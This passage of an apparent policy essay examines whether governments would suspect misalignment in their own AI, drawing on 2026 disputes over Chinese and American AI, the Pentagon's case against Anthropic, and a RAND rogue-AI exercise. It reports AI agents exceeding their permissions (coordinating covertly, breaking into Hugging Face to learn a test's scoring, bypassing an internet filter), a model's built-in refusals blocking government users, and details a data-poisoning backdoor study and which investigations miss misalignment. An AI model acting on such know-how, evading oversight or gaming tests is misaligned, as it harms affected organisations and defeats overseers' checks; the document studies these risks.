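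On 31 July 2025 the same regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited proposals by American lawmakers that advanced chips be able to report their location. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors and no remote off switch, and the regulator published no evidence to the contrary. The regulator's fear was plausible, since an American law could in principle force Nvidia to add such features, just as Chinese law might force Huawei to help Chinese spies. But China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare helped with that. In January 2026 Chinese authorities reportedly told companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms.

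In July 2026 China's National Vulnerability Database, a government cybersecurity service, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, saying that the program could send a user's location and identifying details to Anthropic without consent. In this case the code existed. An Anthropic engineer, quoted in CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*, had already said that it was an experiment, begun in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and rivals who train their own models on Claude's answers. He said that Anthropic was about to remove it. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the company also pointed out that it had never authorised anyone in China to use the program.

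"Backdoor" is a strong word for code that identifies users, and China had an interest in discrediting an American company. Still, the warning was in one way better than the American order against DeepSeek, because Anthropic could satisfy the complaint by changing its product. The warning listed the affected versions, 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, and told users they could uninstall the program or upgrade to a version without the tracking code, according to Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool*. The Chinese technology company Alibaba went further and banned its staff from using Claude Code.

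But even this warning was about something Anthropic had done on purpose. Neither government seems to have asked whether the other's AI might be pursuing aims its makers did not know about.

### The ownership test

In most of these cases, officials asked who controlled the company and what a government could force it to do. They seldom asked how the product behaved, and when they did, the answer rarely determined their decision.

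Much American law restricts technology because of its foreign links, although in 2026 the Pentagon also used supply-chain law against Anthropic, an American company. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that from 30 June 2027 the Department of War may not buy goods that include anything made by companies on its list of Chinese military companies. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describes a proposed rule that, starting in December 2027, would stop federal agencies from buying chips traceable to three named Chinese makers, even if the chips have no faults.

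Officials have begun to suspect the foreign laboratories that test electronics too. Business Standard's *US bans Chinese AI firm DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) reports that American regulators scheduled a vote for 29 October 2026 on whether to bar all Chinese laboratories from testing electronics for the American market. Chinese laboratories had tested 82 per cent of American electronics the year before.

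A government has good reason to judge a product by its owner when nobody can verify how the product behaves. British engineers spent years examining Huawei's equipment and could not rule out a backdoor, and an AI is much harder to inspect than a network router. Even a perfect inspection would cover only the version inspected, and whoever controls the maker could order a harmful update later. A government can also search a domestic company's offices and prosecute its managers, but it lacks those powers abroad.

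A maker's nationality predicts some of what its AI will say. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's status, and all six Chinese models failed. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared 46 models from 28 laboratories and found that selective refusal to discuss Chinese politics was concentrated in models from China. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek's V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of harmless requests but only 18 per cent of requests involving well-founded criticism of China.

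The prediction is far from perfect, however. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers about China differed from other models' answers, but not in the version hosted by Amazon. An official who looked only at the maker would treat the two versions alike. Researchers can also now inspect this sort of bias to some extent. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method of comparing the inner workings of two models, and used it to find that DeepSeek and Qwen models had a feature linked to agreement with the Chinese government. Because the method looks for differences, it would be less useful for finding a flaw that every available model shared.

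### Why a misaligned domestic AI would pass

An official who judges an AI by its owner assumes that a loyal maker produces a loyal machine. That assumption is reasonable for sabotage, which somebody has to order or carry out, but not for misalignment, because even a patriotic American company could build a misaligned AI without knowing it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is considering 20 AI systems, ten domestic and ten from a rival state. The rival has sabotaged four of its own, and one other system on each side is misaligned by accident. If the government bans all the foreign systems, it removes five of the six dangerous ones and loses five sound ones. The share of dangerous systems falls from 30 to 10 per cent, but the chance that a given domestic system is misaligned is still one in ten. An official who replaced a Chinese model with an American one could easily believe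 that he had dealt with both sabotage and accidental misalignment.

R1's insecure code shows how this might happen. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, nobody in Beijing ordered the flaw, and an American model could acquire a similar one through its own training. CrowdStrike thought other models might have similar biases with different triggers. The DeepSeek ban would remove R1's flaw, but an official who asked only who owned a model would have no reason to look for a similar flaw in an American one.

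Banning foreign systems might even make it harder to act on a later warning about a domestic system. Each ban leaves a government with fewer alternatives, so withdrawing one of the remaining systems would be more disruptive. Under the signal-detection rule, the government should then demand stronger evidence before doing so. This hardly matters for DeepSeek, because the American government had better models available. It would matter much more for a government that had excluded every foreign supplier and depended on a single domestic AI.

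## How the United States treated its own AI systems in 2026

In March 2026 the US Department of War used supply-chain law to declare Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, a risk to national security. It ordered Claude's removal, although American forces relied on the model and used it in that year's war with Iran. Officials objected to limits that Anthropic had openly placed on Claude and did not suspect it of having hidden aims, so the order contradicts the discounting thesis less than it first seems to. When AI agents did act against instructions that summer, the government responded much more mildly.

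### The contract dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of their dispute with Anthropic, Claude's maker, is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

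Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, had fewer restrictions than the public one. The Department could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development. Two uses remained off limits: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human deciding each attack.

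In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible a kind of surveillance that existing law had never anticipated.

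Amodei's point about reliability was a warning about the government's own AI from the people who had built it. It concerned ordinary error rather than treachery, but the discounting thesis should still cover it. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", then said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. That looks like discounting, but NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, so it may have thought the warning made no practical difference. The California court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* explains that the Department also held that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

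Relations had also worsened over an overseas military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when talking to a software supplier. Nobody has established whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or that the job was right. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection.

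Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin thought these threats inconsistent. A government that really expected a company to sabotage its software would be unlikely to force that company to supply more of it, even though a system can be both dangerous and indispensable.

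### The exclusion and the Department's fear

Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments like Hegseth's six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government later admitted that it had no legal basis for this order. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the company was a supply-chain risk, and two days later the Department's chief information officer gave its branches 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that this label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

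Michael had set out the Department's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. Michael said the risk had grown in stages, as Anthropic insisted on its terms, demanded an "approval role" in operations, criticised the Department in the press and then questioned how the military was using its technology. None of these stages involved anything Claude had done.

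Michael later explained what he meant by an approval role. He said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to the limits. If that is accurate, his objection was serious, because no commander wants to wait for a company to answer the phone during an attack.

Anthropic answered that it could not do what the memo warned about. Once somebody installs Claude on a military system, the company cannot see what users type, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. According to Courthouse News, Anthropic's lawyer said at the appeal hearing in May that it was factually incorrect that the company could shut Claude down while American jets were about to strike Iran.

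The Department then changed its argument. Law & Crime quotes a court filing in which Anthropic complained that Hegseth had stopped claiming the company held a veto over installed models. He now said his "true concern" was that Anthropic would secretly build limits into a future model, and that the Department's tests might miss them.

This revised fear is surprisingly similar to the fear that a misaligned AI would pass its tests. It suggests that officials can take seriously that tests might miss something hidden in a system they rely on. But their concern grew out of a dispute with people who had a motive to hide something. In court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. If the Department's tests cannot detect limits that a company has hidden on purpose, they may also miss aims that nobody intended, in Claude or in the models that replaced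 it.

Lin doubted that the fear was sincere. Michael's memo came three days after Hegseth publicly announced its conclusion, and the Department had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before March. The Department's own rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while also negotiating the contract, two roles that the Navy's submarine safety programme keeps separate.

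### Two rulings

Hegseth had acted under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lin suspended one designation on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed one company's finances against having judges manage how the Department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The war with Iran therefore helped the Department keep the second designation in force after that court's first ruling.

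The final rulings also differed. Lin struck down one designation on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September, in case No. 26-1049. According to the National Law Review, the outcomes depended heavily on the wording of the two laws.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
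| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

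Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority in Washington, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. Lin discussed only one example, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the public version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

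According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". A misaligned AI could fail in the same way, but Katsas was referring to limits that Anthropic would build in deliberately.

At the hearing in May, the judges came closer to doubting the model itself. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas calling it "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". These concerns apply to any advanced AI, so they are sensible reasons for caution but poor reasons to replace one company's model with another's.

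Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law to stop sabotage and deception, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being declared a national security threat. The National Law Review partly agrees with this criticism, noting that the ruling could cover any software company able to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

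The best case for the Department is that a supplier creates uncertainty whenever it reserves control over lawful military uses of a vital product. Thayer (2026) made this argument, which does not depend on sabotage, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. A fuel company that kept the right to refuse particular missions would create the same problem. This is a reasonable worry about who commands the armed forces, but it has little to do with whether an AI is trustworthy.

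Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, former officials, including the former CIA director Leon Panetta, supported the request. The administration opposed it on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

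Thayer's think tank also opposed the rehearing. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that the think tank cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI. A company can avoid giving its opponents such material by not warning the public about its technology. In the California case, 38 people who work in AI told Lin that the government's measures would discourage open debate about the risks. If they are right, people who see dangers in a military AI may not warn officials, much as Stalin's officers learnt which reports to hold back.

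### Using Claude against Iran, and removing it

American forces kept using Claude during the legal dispute. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran even after the contract talks had collapsed. Central Command used Claude to generate targets through the Maven system. Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that the Department was contradicting itself by wanting to keep Claude for up to six more months while forbidding its contractors to use it.

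If Michael believed his own memo, the Department was choosing targets with a tool that he thought a hostile company could disable during a battle. He may not have fully believed it. Lin pointed to an email of 4 March, the day after the formal determination, in which Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Or officials may have believed the memo but been unable to do without Claude. That would fit the discounting thesis well, since they would have distrusted the system but kept using it simply because they needed it, as Moscow had with its Cambridge spies.

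Agencies dropped Claude at different speeds, which suggests that need did matter. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's staffing, blocked Claude as soon as Trump gave his order. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The military gave itself 180 days, which ran out at the start of September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven had switched months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

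All these agencies were responding to the same alleged danger from the same supplier, but the one that depended most on Claude took longest to stop using it. This was partly because military systems are harder to change and Trump's order allowed the extra time. Even so, a six-month delay would be alarming if the warning had been about a treacherous AI, because the military could use such a system through most of a war in that time.

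Michael told the reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it. The replacements included OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, though he had an obvious interest in saying the change had gone well. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed the limits of the government's AI platform, which did not let users build agents.

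Having several suppliers should make a future warning easier to heed, because acting on a false alarm would do less harm. If the Department had switched off Claude overnight in February, it would have lost its only classified model. By the autumn it could have dropped one supplier and carried on with the others, unless all their models shared the same flaw.

The government also made an exception for a product it badly wanted. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software. According to news reports that Lin cites, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, soon began using it. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. Few products would be more useful to a saboteur, so it is hard to see how officials who really feared sabotage by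 Anthropic could have welcomed this one.

### Agents that acted against instructions

Claude's maker intended its refusals, but in July 2026 a different company lost control of its AI, which fits the definition of misalignment much better. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

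METR published its investigation in August. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Nobody had told them to attack another company, and no enemy had tampered with them.

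On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations since April during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. Dima's *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (2026) also lists Google and Meta among the companies whose models took unforeseen or forbidden steps during testing, though without major consequences so far.

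### What the companies did

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got round the filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, Reuters reported.

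Anthropic suspended its outside hacking tests in August and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. On 30 November Amodei announced that each new model would get six extra weeks of work on its values before large-scale training. He said no incident at Anthropic had prompted the decision. According to Dima, the policy runs until January, when the company will decide whether to extend it, and Anthropic has moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards. Amodei estimated that Anthropic was six to 12 months ahead of its big Chinese rivals, and leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a significant delay.

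These pauses count against Shlegeris's argument that even clear evidence of misalignment might not persuade a developer to stop. OpenAI stopped some of its work even though this set it back somewhat and competitors were close behind. But the August pauses were short, the companies chose their scope, and the Hugging Face attack was already public when OpenAI announced its first pause. A company that had caught the same behaviour in private would have felt less pressure to stop.

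### What the government did

Some officials did react to the incidents. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported in September. According to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI called the suit unfair. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill about incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

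President Trump refused to slow the AI industry down. In mid-September, after Amodei had called for the leading companies to pace their work, Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He later said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord that commits the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee safety.

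Four days earlier the United States had announced that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks. This is some evidence that rivals can discuss a danger they share, but the channel is useful only if each side reports its own failures. In November Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official who now works for OpenAI, advised American negotiators to be "very aware" of what information they could expect in return for theirs. Such caution is normal between rivals, but if both sides are this careful, neither may learn much.

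Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic four days after it refused a contract term. By contrast, eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into another company, the White House's main response was a voluntary accord, and the Pentagon was moving classified work to OpenAI's models. OpenAI says that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, the two uses over which the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's terms may differ in details that matter to the military, such as who decides on an exception, but the Pentagon does not seem to have found the limits alone intolerable.

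The incidents did not change what officials said about Anthropic either. By November, break-ins by its models had been public for months, but Michael did not cite them when CNBC asked him on 20 November whether the company was still a supply-chain risk. He said it "definitely" was, "just because, frankly," it would not do what the Department needed. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, although RedState's account of the case says the company had permitted weapons development.

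There are innocent reasons for the difference in treatment. OpenAI's agents escaped from a company's test, not from a military network, and the damage was small. The Pentagon may have carefully checked the versions it bought. Cancelling a contract is also much easier than regulating an industry. But an official looking for signs of misalignment in the military's own AI would have found the events of July far more worrying than a dispute over terms of service.

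### What one country's conduct can show

The US government's decision in 2026 to give up Claude, an Anthropic AI model its forces were using in a war with Iran, shows that a government facing an enemy can do this. The case is much weaker evidence of how governments usually behave, because Trump and Hegseth had a political quarrel with Anthropic that other leaders might not have, and other suppliers were eager to take its place. Iran was also a far weaker enemy than China or Russia would be, so losing Claude for a few weeks would not have threatened the survival of the United States.

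There is also no peacetime case for comparison. In his memo, Michael held it against Anthropic that its staff had asked questions "during a time of active military operations", which suggests that fighting made officials less patient with a supplier's doubts. But the same officials might have excluded the company in peacetime too, because they began demanding "all lawful uses" months before the war with Iran.

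Leaders in the United States differed in their attitudes. Senior officials distrusted a supplier, and two appeal judges deferred to them, while a third judge and Lin did not defer. The companies, which knew most about how their models behaved, acted on signs of misalignment more quickly than the White House did. They also had the least choice about acting, since customers and investors could see that they had lost control of their products.

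The public record contains almost nothing from serving officers. Retired senior officers and former service secretaries filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but it concerned how the company was treated, and its signers no longer had to use the company's software in war. The views of Maven's users are known mainly from Michael. Like the West Point cadets, the officers who used Claude against Iran may have worried more about mistakes than about malice. They would also have been among the first to notice if Claude chose a strange target or left out a report, but nothing public so far shows whether anyone asked them to watch for this.

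## Whether suspicion would fall on the enemy's AI or on one's own

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic because of what the company might do to Claude, not because Claude might disobey instructions without anyone intending it to. Leaders at war have a strong reason to think this way, since they look for danger where they expect an enemy. A leader could therefore become much more suspicious in wartime without ever suspecting his own AI.

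### How an outside threat affects trust at home

The sociologist Lewis Coser argued in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) that conflict with outsiders tends to bind a group together. This might make officials less suspicious of their own government's AI, because the company that built it and the soldiers who use it belong to the group. An official who would question a contractor's assurances in peacetime may accept them in wartime, when he sees the contractor as a partner. Coser also thought that groups in a long struggle become less tolerant of members who dissent, as an engineer does when he says that the army's best system may be treacherous.

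In *Conflict and Cohesion* (1976), Arthur Stein reviewed the research and found that outside conflict unites groups only under certain conditions. The conflict has to threaten the group, affect all its members alike and seem to have a solution. The group also needs some unity beforehand and leaders who can hold it together. The Vietnam War met few of these conditions in the United States, and it divided Americans bitterly.

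Stein's conditions may help explain why the war with Iran did not stop the Pentagon from quarrelling with Anthropic. Iran posed little direct threat to most Americans, so they had little reason to unite. In a war for survival, the same officials might have trusted an American supplier more. But Stein reviewed evidence about how people treat one another, so it is only a guess that the officials would also trust the supplier's AI more.

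An AI that became misaligned through ordinary training is also hard to suspect, because no enemy caused the misalignment. People who investigate treachery usually look for a person, and ask who met the enemy, who needed money and who could reach the files. Those questions would not reveal the problem.

### Searches for traitors in 1940 and 1942

But war also makes people suspicious of their own side. In May 1940 Germany overran the Netherlands in days, and many in Britain blamed a "fifth column" of secret German helpers behind the lines. Sir Nevile Bland, the British envoy who had just escaped from The Hague, warned that even the humblest German or Austrian kitchen maid could be a danger.

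British tribunals had already examined about 73,000 Germans and Austrians one by one and ordered fewer than 600 interned. After the panic began, the government interned about 27,000 people, including Italians. Many were Jewish refugees who had more reason than most Britons to want Hitler defeated. In July a German submarine sank the Arandora Star, which was carrying internees to Canada, and more than 800 people died. No organised fifth column was ever found among the refugees, and Britain had released most of the internees by the end of 1941.

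Meanwhile MI5, the British security service, found a real leak by watching what people did. Tyler Kent, a cipher clerk at the American embassy in London, had copied secret telegrams between Churchill and Roosevelt, and MI5 found him through its agents in the pro-Nazi circle he had joined. But in the same year MI5 hired the Cambridge spy Anthony Blunt. He was English and well connected, so a search for suspicious foreigners would not have found him.

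The United States made a similar mistake on a larger scale. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed an order in February 1942 under which the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast and sent them to camps. About two-thirds were American citizens. Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer who knew the community well, had argued that the government should judge people individually. General John DeWitt, who commanded the region, instead called the absence of any sabotage so far "a disturbing and confirming indication" that it would come. Angleton later reasoned in much the same way about Soviet defectors. In *Personal Justice Denied* (1982), a commission set up by Congress found no documented case of espionage or sabotage by Japanese Americans on the West Coast and blamed their removal on racial prejudice, war hysteria and a failure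 of political leadership.

Hawaii was much closer to the enemy, and more than a third of its people had Japanese ancestry, but the authorities there interned fewer than 2,000 of them. The islands could not easily have done without the rest, who included many of the carpenters repairing the damage at Pearl Harbor. This fits what the discounting thesis says about need, although the suspicion was unfounded, so the restraint was right. But Hawaii also differed from California in being under martial law and having less organised hostility to Japanese Americans.

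These cases show that an enemy can make a government turn on its own people on very weak evidence. But both governments chose their suspects mostly by group membership and paid much less attention to conduct. A government that did the same with AI would judge a model by who owns it, and would clear a misaligned domestic AI as easily as a search for foreigners would have cleared Blunt.

The result would be different if leaders came to see AI systems as a group of their own. If one system caused a disaster, a general who thought of them all as a kind of foreigner might turn against every system his army used, even the sound ones.

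### Paranoid thinking in organisations

In *Paranoid Cognition in Social Systems* (1998), the psychologist Roderick Kramer argued that when ordinary people distrust their colleagues too much, the cause is often their situation and not a mental illness. People who feel different from those around them, feel watched, or are unsure of their standing become self-conscious. They then monitor others closely and brood on what they notice. They start to see a plot in a phone call that a colleague simply forgot to return, a mistake Kramer called the sinister attribution error.

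War could put a leader in this situation, since rivals may be waiting for him to fail, the press is watching him, and a lost battle could end his career. But on Kramer's account, he would brood mostly about people who could judge or replace him. He would therefore more naturally suspect an engineer who brings bad news than the AI, which has no obvious interest in his job.

A politician who has learnt to distrust flatterers might still start to wonder why his AI adviser always agrees with him. That would be reasonable, since developers have found that training can teach AI systems to please their users. In *When Paranoia Makes Sense* (2002), Kramer himself defended a "prudent" form of suspicion that leads people to collect better information. Brooding suspicion would be less useful, because a leader might then read malice into every odd answer, including the many that are ordinary mistakes.

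### Tampering by an enemy

Fear of an enemy could most directly lead a government to suspect its own AI if its leaders believed the enemy had tampered with it. They would then have a culprit to look for and a motive they understand. An enemy might hack the developer's computers and alter the model, or bribe an employee to do so. It might also poison the training data by planting material that teaches the model to misbehave. Because developers collect much of their training data from the public web, an enemy could do this without owning the company or entering its buildings.

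Researchers had assumed that a poisoner would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data, with three repeats of each combination and some variations in the amount of clean data.

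Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor, so that the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. They measured how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger, and counted an increase in unpredictability of more than 50 on their scale as a successful attack.

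The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size acquired the backdoor and their scores rose by more than 200. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training data. At 0.1 per cent, the share that an earlier study used, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

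The result also held at a later stage, when developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Souly and colleagues taught a version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model kept refusing and did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned one. An army that ran ordinary tests on such a model would probably have found nothing wrong.

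This makes it easier to believe that an enemy could sabotage an AI, but it does not show that a military one could be sabotaged. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and teaching a model to spare certain targets might take far more documents. In a related test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers did not check whether their backdoors would survive the full safety training that models get before release. An enemy would also have to plant the documents long before the war and hope that the developer used them.

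An enemy might gain something by claiming to have poisoned a government's AI, even if he had planted nothing. A government that knows 250 documents can be enough to poison a model has more reason to believe him, and it could search billions of documents without being sure that the claim was false.

### What a search for tampering would find

A leader who suspected sabotage would order an investigation, so his fear of the enemy would bring scrutiny to his own AI. Whether the investigators found misalignment would depend on how they searched.

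| What investigators do | Sabotage by an enemy | Accidental misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Look for planted documents in the training data | Could find it, if the documents stand out | Would probably miss it |
| Check who had access to the model and whether its files have changed | Could find an intruder, but not poisoned data | Would miss it |
| Compare the model with an earlier, trusted copy | Could find a later change | Would miss it if both copies have the flaw |
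| Test how the model behaves in many situations | Could find it if a test happens to include the trigger | Could find it, unless the model recognises the tests |

Counterintelligence officers are good at searching for an intruder or a planted file, but those searches would not reveal harmful aims that an AI developed without anyone tampering with it. Only the behavioural tests can find both sabotage and accidental misalignment, because they do not depend on how the AI became dangerous. To catch accidental misalignment, investigators would have to keep testing after they had ruled out the enemy.

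Leaders who check their own AI for enemy sabotage might still overlook accidental misalignment, because a clean result is reassuring. Suppose that out of 100 AI systems, the enemy has sabotaged ten, another ten are misaligned by accident and 80 are sound. A search for tampering catches eight of the sabotaged systems and none of the others. Of the 92 that pass, 12, or 13 per cent, are dangerous. A minister who thought only about sabotage would put the danger at 2 per cent and might give the AI more authority.

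Leaders could also blame an enemy for something their own AI had done. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. In a crisis between two nuclear powers, wrongly suspecting the other side for a week could start a war.

### RAND's exercise with a rogue AI

The think tank RAND used an exercise called Robot Insurgency to explore how officials might handle that uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs, which began in spring 2025. In each, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the US National Security Council. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Only in the last run were all the players officials.

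In the first round, a cyberattack had hit American vehicles, drones, robots, power supplies and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and the players did not know who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the organisers told them that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown goals had carried out the attack, were spreading across the world's networks and had begun taking over factories.

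The players discussed several possible culprits in the first round, including China, terrorists and a rogue AI, and wanted a very different response to each. If China was to blame, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were to blame, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop it spreading. A wrong guess would have been very damaging, because a government could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week.

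Some steps made sense whoever was responsible. The players suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. A government with doubts about its own AI could look for similar steps that would limit the damage whether the cause was sabotage, misalignment or an ordinary fault.

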